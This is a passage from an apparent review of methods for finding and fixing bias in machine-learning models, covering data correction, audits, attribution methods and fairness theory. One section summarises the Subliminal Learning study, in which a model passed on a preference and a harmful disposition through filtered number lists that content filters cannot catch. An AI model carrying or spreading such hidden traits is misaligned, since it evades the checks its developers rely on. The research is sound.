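The remedy for a suspect record depends on what is wrong with it. Relabelling keeps the most information, but if the suspicion is false, it replaces a correct label with a wrong one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a method flags 200 records, of which 120 are wrong. Reversing all the flagged labels corrects 120 and spoils 80. The method also missed 80 errors, so 160 labels, or 16 per cent, are still wrong. Deleting the flagged records instead leaves 80 wrong labels among 800, or 10 per cent.

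Deletion therefore looks safer if nobody can check the records by hand. But it mainly harms small groups, which may have few records to spare. It can also remove evidence of past discrimination that an auditor will later want to see, so an office that deletes records for training should keep the originals.

Reweighting, which Amsterdam used on its welfare model, keeps every record but makes some count for more. It suits a group that has too few records but correct labels. In the age task it matched D3M, and in the sentence task it hardly helped. If the small group's labels are unreliable, reweighting amplifies the errors. For example, if a group makes up 10 per cent of the records and a fifth of its labels are wrong, the mislabelled records carry 2 per cent of the total weight. Reweighting the group to half the total weight raises their share to 10 per cent.

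Some faults in training data cannot be fixed by deleting, relabelling or reweighting records. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected real chest X-rays, with their original disease labels, so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. The trained network reached 97.9 per cent accuracy on validation images with the same pattern and about 40 per cent on images with the pattern reversed. No record was false, and reweighting could not help because the data contained no healthy patients X-rayed from front to back and no patients with enlarged hearts X-rayed from back to front. Only new X-rays of these kinds could have taught the network to distinguish an enlarged heart from the direction of the X-ray.

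The same researchers tested whether new data could correct errors in two other settings, a simulated search for the best experimental conditions and an image task with a planted patch. Data aimed at the known error corrected it better than the same amount of general data. The researchers had to know both the error and the truth beforehand, and they say the method does not discover unknown errors. Collecting more data also does not correct labels that come from a prejudiced source, such as the job ratings in Suresh and Guttag's example, and it may require asking a disadvantaged group for even more personal information.

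### Biases that no record displays

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that the usual way of cleaning a text collection, looking for passages with objectionable content, can fail. They made a language model favour owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl in more than 60 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent before the training. They got similar results with other preferences, and with a model they had trained to behave harmfully.

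A content filter would find nothing in such data. A similarity search like Steerling-8B's would also miss these records, because it would return passages about owls. Gradient-based methods might do better in principle, because they measure a record's effect on the parameters, not its apparent subject. But the preference was spread over thousands of lists, each with a tiny effect, and current estimates probably could not separate these effects from noise.

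The transfer largely failed when the two models had different starting points, so the signal seems to consist of patterns peculiar to one model. Hospital records written by people shouldn't contain such patterns. The finding matters most to developers who train a model on text generated by a closely related one, as many now do. If the model that generated the text is biased against a group, deleting every passage that mentions the group may not keep the bias out of the new model. The experiments covered only animals, trees and general harmfulness, so they don't show whether a social stereotype would transfer as easily.

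### From a record to the step that altered it

Influence scores are calculated from the training table as it stands, but a wrong value may have entered the table long after someone recorded the original value. If the benefits office only deleted its records with a household size of zero, the import software that wrote those zeros would still write them into the next batch.

*PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) combines influence scores with a provenance graph, a record of every operation that produced each table, row and value. The system starts from a suspicious prediction, ranks either the training records or the features by their effect on it, and looks them up in the graph. A user can then trace a suspect value back to the line of code that changed it, correct the code and rerun the process. The graph is too large to search without a starting point, which the ranking provides,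 but it shows how a record came to look as it does, which influence scores alone do not.

Lazzaro and colleagues list a framework, a way of working and a live demonstration as their contributions, so later studies will need to measure how often this approach leads users to the true cause of a bias. The ranking also relies on influence functions and a related gradient method, which may be unreliable in deep networks and could send users to the wrong part of the graph. The graph starts only when data enters the software, so it would lead an analyst to the import step that wrote the zeros, but not to the reason one branch left the field blank.

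### Auditing the data before training

Researchers can find some faults in a data set without a finished model. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, scores every recorded attribute of a data set, such as a patient's age or the clinic that took a picture. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues describe it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), and ICT&health reported on it in July 2026 in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a similar method for medical images.

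The first score, utility, measures how much an attribute A reveals about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that half of a set of skin pictures show cancer, and that a ruler is visible in 80 per cent of the cancer pictures and 20 per cent of the others. Without knowing about the ruler, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing whether a ruler is visible reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.28 bits. The tool also adjusts this figure for the number of categories and for chance. The second score, detectability, measures how well a separate model can recover the attribute from the pictures. A cue is dangerous if it scores high on both, because a model can then detect it and use it to predict the label.

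The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* explains how rulers in photographs can bias a model. A cancer clinic often photographs lesions next to a ruler, and a general clinic may not. A model that has learned to rely on the ruler will fail on a patient's own smartphone picture.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign.

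| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The size of the original picture probably indicates which camera or clinic it came from. It was still detectable after the researchers resized all the pictures to the same dimensions. To estimate how much such a cue could harm performance, they added an artificial mark with the same utility to the training pictures and reversed its relation to the label in the test. The AUC fell by about 0.2 in this worst case.

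The utility of zero in the bottom row means that skin colour does not help to predict the label in this data set. A model could still do badly on dark skin if it was trained on few examples of it. The tool also treats the labels as correct, so the table would not reveal cancers that doctors missed at the same rate in every group.

For recognising stigmatising language about patients in medical notes, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. But specialty is a proxy for both, since all the obstetric patients were women and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black.

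The third data set, 34,386 records from intensive care, contained a fault much like the missing heart rates in the pneumonia data. A negative number stood for a missing temperature, and the tool ranked "temperature missing" among the most detectable attributes. Use of a ventilator also ranked high, but ventilation is a sign of severe illness and may be a valid predictor of death. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to decide which high-scoring attributes are faults. The tool can score only recorded attributes, so the ruler would not appear in the results if nobody had noted which pictures contained one.

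Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) also examine the data set in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. They use a learning curve, which shows how a model's performance changes as it is trained on more records.

### When a transparent model still helps

None of these methods requires the model being repaired to be readable. D3M worked on ordinary image networks, and G-AUDIT doesn't need a final model. Choosing a readable model also doesn't make its training records fairer. In a simulated clinical audit, *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* found a statistically significant gender gap of 0.256 in a logistic regression, while the gap in a random forest was 0.055 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

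A transparent model has an advantage when nobody yet knows what to look for. Influence scores and D3M start from a chosen fairness measure or a set of wrong predictions, and G-AUDIT starts from a list of attributes. Someone reading the heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model could spot the problem knowing only that a normal pulse should not raise the risk of death.

Attribution is also more reliable for the simplest transparent models, because the assumptions behind influence functions hold for a penalised logistic regression but fail for a deep network. With a table of a few dozen columns, a developer can fit such a model, look for odd patterns in it, trace each one to the training records behind it, and check the estimate by retraining without those records, which takes seconds. For photographs and long texts, there is usually no readable model of comparable accuracy, so error-prone attribution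 on an opaque model may be the best available way to find records to investigate.

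## Controlled experiments: whether explanations reveal a known bias

An auditor who has only an opaque model may have to rely on post hoc explanations of its outputs. Researchers can test these explanations by planting or measuring a bias and then checking whether the explanations reveal it. They do fairly well when the tester already knows which word or mark to look for, but badly when nobody suspects the bias. People who see the explanations also seldom reject a faulty model.

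A transparent model prevents explanations that describe the model wrongly, but an explanation can still fail because it correctly describes something other than the bias or because the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### Feature attribution in one example

Researchers most often test feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest version, occlusion, hides one part at a time and records how the output changes. Suppose a website uses a model to estimate the probability that a comment is toxic, and removes every comment above 0.5. The model gives "The Muslim family next door complained again" a probability of 0.62. The table shows invented results for hiding four of the words.

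| Hidden word | Probability without it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.35 | +0.27 |
| family | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| complained | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| again | 0.60 | +0.02 |

The model relies most on "Muslim", and without that word the website would keep the comment. The table does not establish that the model treats Muslims worse than other religious groups. Testing that requires replacing "Muslim" with words for other groups and comparing the probabilities. If the probability is 0.40 with "Christian" and 0.54 with "Jewish", the original 0.62 is 0.15 above their average of 0.47. If the probability were 0.62 with all three words, the attribution for "Muslim" would still be +0.27, even though the model would be treating the three religions alike.

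Hiding every word in turn is slow, so many methods instead use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, so each word gets a list of gradients, which the method has to reduce to a single value. Averaging lets positive and negative entries cancel, so 0.3 and −0.3 give zero. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives 0.42 for the same entries, but it discards the direction of the effect.

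### Spotting biased predictions in hate-speech detection

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of feature attribution on models that detect hate speech. They took comments that mentioned a race (Black or White), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish) from two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. The researchers left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify the comments, and asked three chat models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, whether each comment was toxic.

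For each prediction, they computed two numbers. Reliance is the largest attribution, positive or negative, of any word that names the group. Individual unfairness is how much the predicted probability changes (0.15 in the invented example) when words for other groups replace those words. If attribution reveals bias, predictions with high reliance should also have high unfairness. The table shows the correlation between the two for comments about race in Civil Comments.

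| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the better methods are effective at detecting biased predictions. That seems right for BERT, where the best correlation between reliance and unfairness is 0.66, so reliance accounts for roughly 44 per cent (0.66 squared) of the variation in unfairness. For Qwen3 4B, the best figure is about 10 per cent. Reliance could still help an auditor decide which of Qwen3 4B's predictions to examine first, but many unfair ones would rank low.

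The success of occlusion is also not very surprising, because hiding "Muslim" is nearly the same experiment as replacing it with "Christian". An auditor with a list of group words can make the replacement and measure the unfairness directly. Attribution does not need a complete list to work. Cutting the gender words from 222 for each gender to five pronouns hardly changed the results.

Asking a language model to detect the bias worked much worse than using L2 gradient scores. Qwen3 4B judged that stereotypes had influenced 86 of its 4,000 predictions about race, but those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest (0.065 against 2.59 percentage points). A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399 predictions, which had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, against 2.35 for the others. The half of the predictions with the highest L2 gradient scores averaged 5.02 points, against 0.09 for the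 other half. Both judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, so a current model might do better.

The choice of attribution method matters a great deal, and a common test for choosing one would have been misleading here. The test checks whether an attribution is faithful to the model by hiding the words it ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction moves. On BERT, the DecompX method did best on this test but had a correlation of only 0.40 with unfairness. Occlusion without direction had the highest correlation, despite one of the lowest test scores. The test covers all the words in a comment, but detecting this kind of bias depends only on the words that name a group.

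### Choosing a fair model and training one

Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution can help an organisation choose the fairest of several candidate models. They prepared seven versions of each small model and four of each chat model, most of them with a technique to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average reliance, measured on a few hundred validation comments, and compared this with the ranking by individual unfairness on test comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly on the validation comments. For the chat models, direct measurement reproduced the test ranking exactly.

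The researchers suggest that techniques for reducing bias also change a model's attributions, so the same reliance score can mean different things in two models. They advise against using attribution for this purpose, particularly because it often takes more computation than the direct measurement. Neither approach did better than chance at predicting which version would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy or error rates.

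Attribution was more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty for relying on group words:

L = L_task + α · L_debias

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises the attributions of the group words, and α sets the balance between them. The table shows results for BERT on comments about race, in percentage points. The attributions come from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

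| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 1.04 | 3.34 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 8.85 | 2.14 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 |

A false negative here is a toxic comment that the model labels harmless. Before the penalty, the model missed such comments much more often for one race than for the other. The penalty removed most of that gap and lowered accuracy by about one point, but it tripled the gap in false positives, which are harmless comments that the model labels toxic. Each row describes the model that best balanced accuracy with that row's measure on validation data, so even a developer trying to narrow the false positive gap would have widened it. Other attribution methods did better on some measures, and their most consistent benefit was also a smaller gap in false negatives.

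Combining the penalty with older techniques reduced individual unfairness further, in some cases from 0.5 points to 0.001. Such a low figure needs checking against accuracy, because a model that gave every comment the same score would have no individual unfairness.

Penalizing an explanation during training can also make it less useful for detecting bias. Attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each word while processing the others, correlated much less with unfairness after training with a penalty on attention. Occlusion and most of the L2 methods remained useful. An auditor should ask which attribution method the developer used in training and use a different one.

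### Sparse autoencoders and a simulated judge

Attribution points to parts of the input. A sparse autoencoder describes what happens inside the model instead. It is a separate network that rewrites an opaque model's hidden state h as a longer list of features f, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the hidden state from them as ĥ. Its training minimises a loss such as

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

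The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Like Steerling-8B's unknown concepts, these features get descriptions only after training. Their descriptions are based on the texts that activate them.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, tested whether descriptions of a model's features reveal what it learned from. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features and had Qwen3 14B, a chat model, describe each feature in a sentence or two. The same chat model acted as a simulated judge. It saw each test text with a continuation written by one of the two models and descriptions of up to five important features, then had to decide whether the model that wrote the continuation was toxic.

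The descriptions improved the judge's accuracy very little. It did not rise with one or two features, but rose by 2 percentage points with three (95 per cent interval 1 to 3) and by 4 points with five (3 to 5).

Guo and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal judge could do with the same features. Three features held nearly all the information it could use, so the simulated judge missed most of the available information. But the ideal judge has learned from labelled examples how often each pattern of features occurs with each model. An auditor examining one suspect model has no such examples, so the calculation overstates what she could achieve. The experiment also does not show how well a person would do, or whether a model trained on toxic comments would treat any group unfairly.

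The features themselves may be unstable because, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, they depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. In one case they cite, a feature connected with refusing requests appeared in chat transcripts but did not carry over to ordinary web text. They warn that a feature linking gender and profession could fail in the same way, in which case suppressing it would remove the bias only in texts similar to the autoencoder's training text.

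### Explanations that describe the model wrongly

Rudin's argument that any simple imitation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere does not establish whom the errors affect. In 2022, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, using four data sets on income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each data set and counted how often an imitation gave the same answer as the original model for each sex or race.

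LIME, one of the methods, fits a small linear model around a single record. On the bar-exam data, LIME's agreement with the neural network was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than for all students. On the income data, its agreement differed by 20.6 points between women and men. The gaps on the other two data sets were at most 2.4 points. An additive model that imitated the whole bar-exam network did better than LIME, but its agreement for one group was still 13.5 points below its average.

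These errors can lead an auditor to misjudge fairness. In the invented benefits office, the model flagged 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. Suppose an imitation flags 34 and 24 per cent. Anyone who judged the office by the imitation would see a gap of 10 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a general relation. Let E be the imitation's output for a person, B the original's output and e the error, so that E = B + e. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

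gap(E) − gap(B) = mean e in group A − mean e in group B

In the example this is −6 − 4 = −10. Errors within a group can also cancel out. An imitation that wrongly flags ten people in group A and wrongly clears ten others gives the correct selection rate for that group, although it is wrong about twenty people.

SHAP, another popular attribution method, had no such gaps when it used all the features, because its contributions always add up to the model's output. However, the total can be right even if the division among overlapping features is questionable. Gaps also appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short. For the neural network, giving more weight to LIME's mistakes reduced LIME's gaps on three of the four data sets but did not eliminate them.

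They also simulated an admissions officer who relied on explanations of predicted bar-exam results. Unequal explanations led to more than 200 wrong decisions among some 60,000 applicants. They based the officer's behaviour on a study of a different task, so the number is only illustrative.

An explanation can also point to a cue that the model does not use. In a second study from 2022, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures changed more than 85 per cent of its predictions to the category linked to the cue, and as sound if it changed less than 10 per cent.

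They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map for a faulty network, which would highlight only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For plain gradients on the hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 and the sound network's 0.56. On the dog photographs, the faulty network's maps scored 0.71 and the sound network's 0.76, so the sound network's maps were closer to the ideal for a faulty one. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network was using it.

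A transparent model avoids these errors. If an additive model makes the decisions itself, its curves are the exact calculation for every group. The curves can still mislead an auditor about the world, as with the Florida models that gave conflicting results about race.

### Accurate explanations that miss the bias

An explanation may correctly show which parts of an image affect a network's output without showing whether the network treats people unequally. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020), Tong and Kagal trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses, varying the share of men among the doctors and giving the nurses the opposite mix. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of a picture that most affected the output, and examined 200 explanations for each network by hand. They classed an explanation as indicating bias if it highlighted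 the face, head, hair or headwear typical of one sex.

| Men among the doctors in training | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Explanations that indicated bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 19% |
| 75% | 3.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 16% |
| 25% | 9.2 | 18% |
| 0% | 25.9 | 19% |

The accuracy gap varied more than tenfold, while the explanations stayed almost the same. An auditor with only the balanced network's explanations would have seen that 16 per cent looked biased, and could not have known that this was close to the minimum. The highlighted regions may well have been correct in every case, but a network can use a face without using the person's sex, so a highlighted face does not show whether the network used sex.

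The bias may also be in something that the inspector never checks. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by comparing the faulty and sound networks' maps on pictures without the planted tag. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four attribution methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for the fourth. They conclude that attribution does not reveal an unknown cue. By their own scale, though, 0.32 to 0.42 is a weak similarity, so those maps did differ. That difference is of little use to a real inspector, who has no sound network to compare with the faulty one. A map of an untagged picture also cannot highlight the tag.

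The study also tested TCAV, which measures how often a concept, such as stripes, pushes the network towards a category. The user supplies pictures of the concept. TCAV detected the tag and a striped pattern when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than attribution. Tests of other concepts gave no sign that anything was wrong. Neither attribution nor TCAV detected a third planted cue, a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

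Hate-speech detectors can be biased against comments that contain no group word for an explanation to highlight. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found detectors were prejudiced against African-American English. If a comment in that dialect doesn't mention race, its reliance score would be zero or undefined, however unfair the prediction. Swapping group words would not reveal the bias either. An auditor would need comments from speakers of different dialects, labeled by people who understand those dialects.

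Transparent models have the same limitation. A points table can show how much a postcode adds to a score without showing that the postcode stands in for ethnic origin. A named concept may also carry information about a group that its name does not indicate.

### What people conclude from explanations

Even when an explanation is accurate and relevant, the reader has to interpret it correctly. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues. The explanations were an attribution map, TCAV scores or a list of influential training pictures, and a control condition showed only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

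| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the faulty model 3, one point lower than people who saw none. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, they had not rejected the model. Seeing the influential pictures lowered the rating of the sound model by the same amount, which suggests general caution more than detection of the fault. Only people who had a warning and saw TCAV scores gave the faulty model a 2. The ratings are fairly noisy, since people with a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty model to the sound one.

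A small audit by Wang and colleagues had somewhat better results. Six annotators read 48 comments about race, saw explanations of a model's predictions, and rated how far each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the measured unfairness when the explanations used occlusion and ignored the direction of each word's effect (95 per cent interval about 0.17 to 0.64, if the comments are treated as independent). The correlation was only 0.12 with a gradient method whose explanations the annotators had rated the easiest to interpret, so ease of interpretation may be a poor guide to whether an explanation helps people detect bias. Because no annotators rated the predictions without an explanation, some of the correlation may have come from reading the comments.

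Experiments on ordinary decisions show why that comparison matters. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced a model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about the model, so most of the improvement probably came from something else, such as closer reading. In two other data sets, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, each kind of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and 1 points. A meta-analysis they cite, covering 370 effects from 106 experimental studies, found that adding explanations to AI advice did not significantly improve decisions.

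Specialists may benefit just as little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right in 82.5 per cent of cases on their own and in 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction. Adding an attribution map raised this to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. The AI was helpful overall, so the experiment does not show whether the maps would have protected the surgeons from a biased AI.

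Readers can also misinterpret a part of a model that they have identified correctly. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model choosing between masculine and feminine forms in Spanish for an English sentence about a doctor. An inspector finds a neuron that causes the masculine form and is active whenever the text mentions a doctor. She may conclude that the model infers sex from profession. But if every doctor in her examples is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may represent "male", which would be harmless when the sentence makes clear that the doctor is a man. She needs sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs to tell which interpretation is correct.

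### When people can see the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, which provide the best evidence on misreading a transparent model. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a weighted sum that anyone can check by hand. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250 each. Four groups used a model with either two or eight features, shown either with its formula or as a black box. The fifth group had no model.

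All four versions gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. Each participant practised on ten apartments with the real prices, then estimated the prices of twelve new ones. The participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

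People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood the model better. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although this would have improved their estimates. On the unusual apartments, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who saw a black box. The second experiment scaled the prices to typical American levels and had similar results.

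The researchers suspected that the formula made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes because it overloaded them with information. In the third experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with a formula were better at correcting the mistakes than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no note, but the difference essentially disappeared when there was one. The formula with eight features also had the worst results on several measures in the first two experiments, although the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

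These participants were laypeople who spent a short time on each apartment and looked at individual prices rather than differences between groups. A professional auditor with a week to study 56 plots might well do better. The mistake was also visible in the apartment's features, whereas a biased label or a proxy may leave nothing unusual in a single record. Still, an office that gives its caseworkers a readable score should not assume they will notice when the score is wrong. The experiments suggest having caseworkers judge each claim before they see the score, and marking claims unlike those in the model's training data.

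## Theory: what reading a model cannot establish

Better training might have prevented many of the mistakes in those experiments. But even a reader who understood every number in a model could not tell from it why the groups' features differ, whether the labels are true, or which errors people are least willing to accept.

### Proxies and mediators

Suppose past investigators at the benefits office added 10 points to the risk rating of everyone in group A for no good reason, and developers train a new model on those ratings after deleting the column for group membership. The groups are equally large, but 80 per cent of group A live in the north of the city, compared with 20 per cent of group B. The average addition is therefore 8 points in the north and 2 in the south, and the best-fitting model gives northerners 6 points more than southerners. It raises group A's average score by 0.8 × 8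 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points and group B's by 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, so 3.6 points of the original 10-point gap remain. With three such features, unrelated to one another within each group, a points table would reproduce about 6.3 of the 10 points.

This argument requires only that the old ratings depend on group membership and that the permitted features carry information about that membership. The entry "north: +6" correctly describes the calculation, but it would look the same if northerners really were overpaid more often, for example because their local branch made more mistakes.

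Deleting the column can also make a model less accurate for the people the deletion was meant to protect. When Chang and colleagues removed sex from an EBM trained on the income data, the loss rose by 5.78 per cent for women and 1.54 per cent for men.

*Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) examines what this means for plots of feature effects. To draw a partial dependence plot for work experience, an auditor sets everyone's experience to one year, averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for two years, three years and so on. The method works even if the auditor can only send inputs to the model and record the outputs. For an additive model, the plot of the score is just the shape function moved up or down, so much of the paper's criticism applies to transparent models too.

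In one simulation of 2,000 job seekers, 63 per cent of one gender and 23 per cent of the other applied for a job. Experience grew with age, but at different rates for the two genders, possibly because of earlier unfair treatment. Experience also raised the chance of an interview, so it was a mediator, a step through which gender affected the result. A model that uses only experience has one curve for everybody, and few people would object to an employer who values experience. The curve does not show why one gender had less experience, or who never applied.

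Partial dependence plots can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. If ten more years of age add a point for men and subtract one for women, the average over equal numbers of each is flat. A transparent model such as an EBM can show both effects in a heat map if it has a joint term for age and sex. Hansen and Loftus conclude that auditors must also consider real-world causes and the source of the data. Their simulation shows that these failures can happen, but does not measure how often they do.

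The best reply to the proxy argument is that an additive model makes proxies unusually easy to measure once the auditor knows who belongs to which group. The gap between the groups' average scores is exactly the sum of the gaps in each feature's average contribution. In the example, living in the north accounts for 6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.6 points, the whole gap. An opaque model doesn't directly provide this breakdown. However, the auditor still has to get the list of group members from outside the model and decide which contributions are justified.

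### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a claim qualifies for investigation if the office paid too much, and the records show overpayment for 50 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B. Two different situations could produce the figure for group B.

| Group B | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly overpaid | 50% | 60% |
| Paid correctly but recorded as overpaid | 10% | 0% |
| Recorded as overpaid | 60% | 60% |

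In World 1 the groups are equally likely to be overpaid, but investigators wrongly recorded an overpayment for 20 per cent of the correctly paid claimants in group B. In World 2 every record is right.

One might hope that the features would distinguish the two worlds, but they need not. Let t be the true share of overpaid claimants among members of group B with a certain set of features. In World 1 the recorded share is

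r = t + 0.2 × (1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.8t

If t is 25 per cent, for example, r is 40 per cent. In World 2 the true share for the same people is 40 per cent. Both worlds therefore produce the same table, so any training method will produce the same model, with the same curves and the same accuracy on test data. *How to be fair?* (2024) proves that the relation between true and recorded rates is linear whenever the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label.

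The records can rule out some versions of World 1. If only 5 per cent of some type of claimant in group B had a recorded overpayment, investigators could not have mislabelled 20 per cent of the correctly paid claimants of every type. But they might have been less suspicious of that type and mislabelled a smaller share of it. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) shows how to recover the true labels by reweighting the records, given an added assumption about how the bias arose. If that assumption is wrong, the reweighting may not recover them.

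Evidence from outside the records can settle the question. The office could draw 100 random claims from group B with a recorded overpayment and have new staff recalculate the payments from payslips and bank statements, without seeing the earlier finding or the claimant's group. They would find about 17 wrong records in World 1, where 10 of every 60 are wrong, and none in World 2. The office could also give investigators copies of the same file that differ only in signs of the claimant's group, and compare their findings.

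*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers on fairness often mention that their labels may be biased but seldom measure the bias. It adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to measure bias in human labels when true answers are available.

Transparent models can still help to decide which records to check. Suppose that claimants with the same features are equally likely to be overpaid in both groups, and that only group B has wrong labels. A type of claimant with a recorded overpayment rate of 10 per cent in group A would then have a recorded rate of 28 per cent in group B, while a type with 90 per cent in group A would have 92 per cent in group B. If separate curves for the two groups showed this pattern, the office should start by checking group B's low-risk claimants. The pattern would be only a clue, because the true rates in World 2 could also follow it.

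### Why measures of fairness conflict

The dispute over COMPAS involved several proportions that one equation connects. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which equals one minus the false discovery rate.

In a group of n people, the model correctly flags n × p × recall. Since precision is the ratio of correct flags to all flags, the number of wrong flags is n × p × recall × (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing by the n × (1 − p) people whom the model should not flag gives the false positive rate:

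false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain the COMPAS figures. If two groups have equal precision but different base rates, they cannot have both equal recall and equal false positive rates, unless the model flags no one wrongly or no one correctly. In the benefits office from the introduction, precision and recall were 75 per cent in both groups, and the base rates were 40 and 20 per cent. The identity gives false positive rates of 16.7 and 6.25 per cent, which match the table in the introduction.

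The office could lower group A's false positive rate to 6.25 per cent and keep its precision at 75 per cent, but recall for that group would fall from 75 to 28 per cent. The office would then miss most of group A's overpayments while still catching three quarters of group B's.

In the Florida data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had equal precision and recall for both groups, its false positive rate would still be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The ratio ProPublica found was nearly two because COMPAS also had higher recall for Black defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for much of the disparity, but not all.

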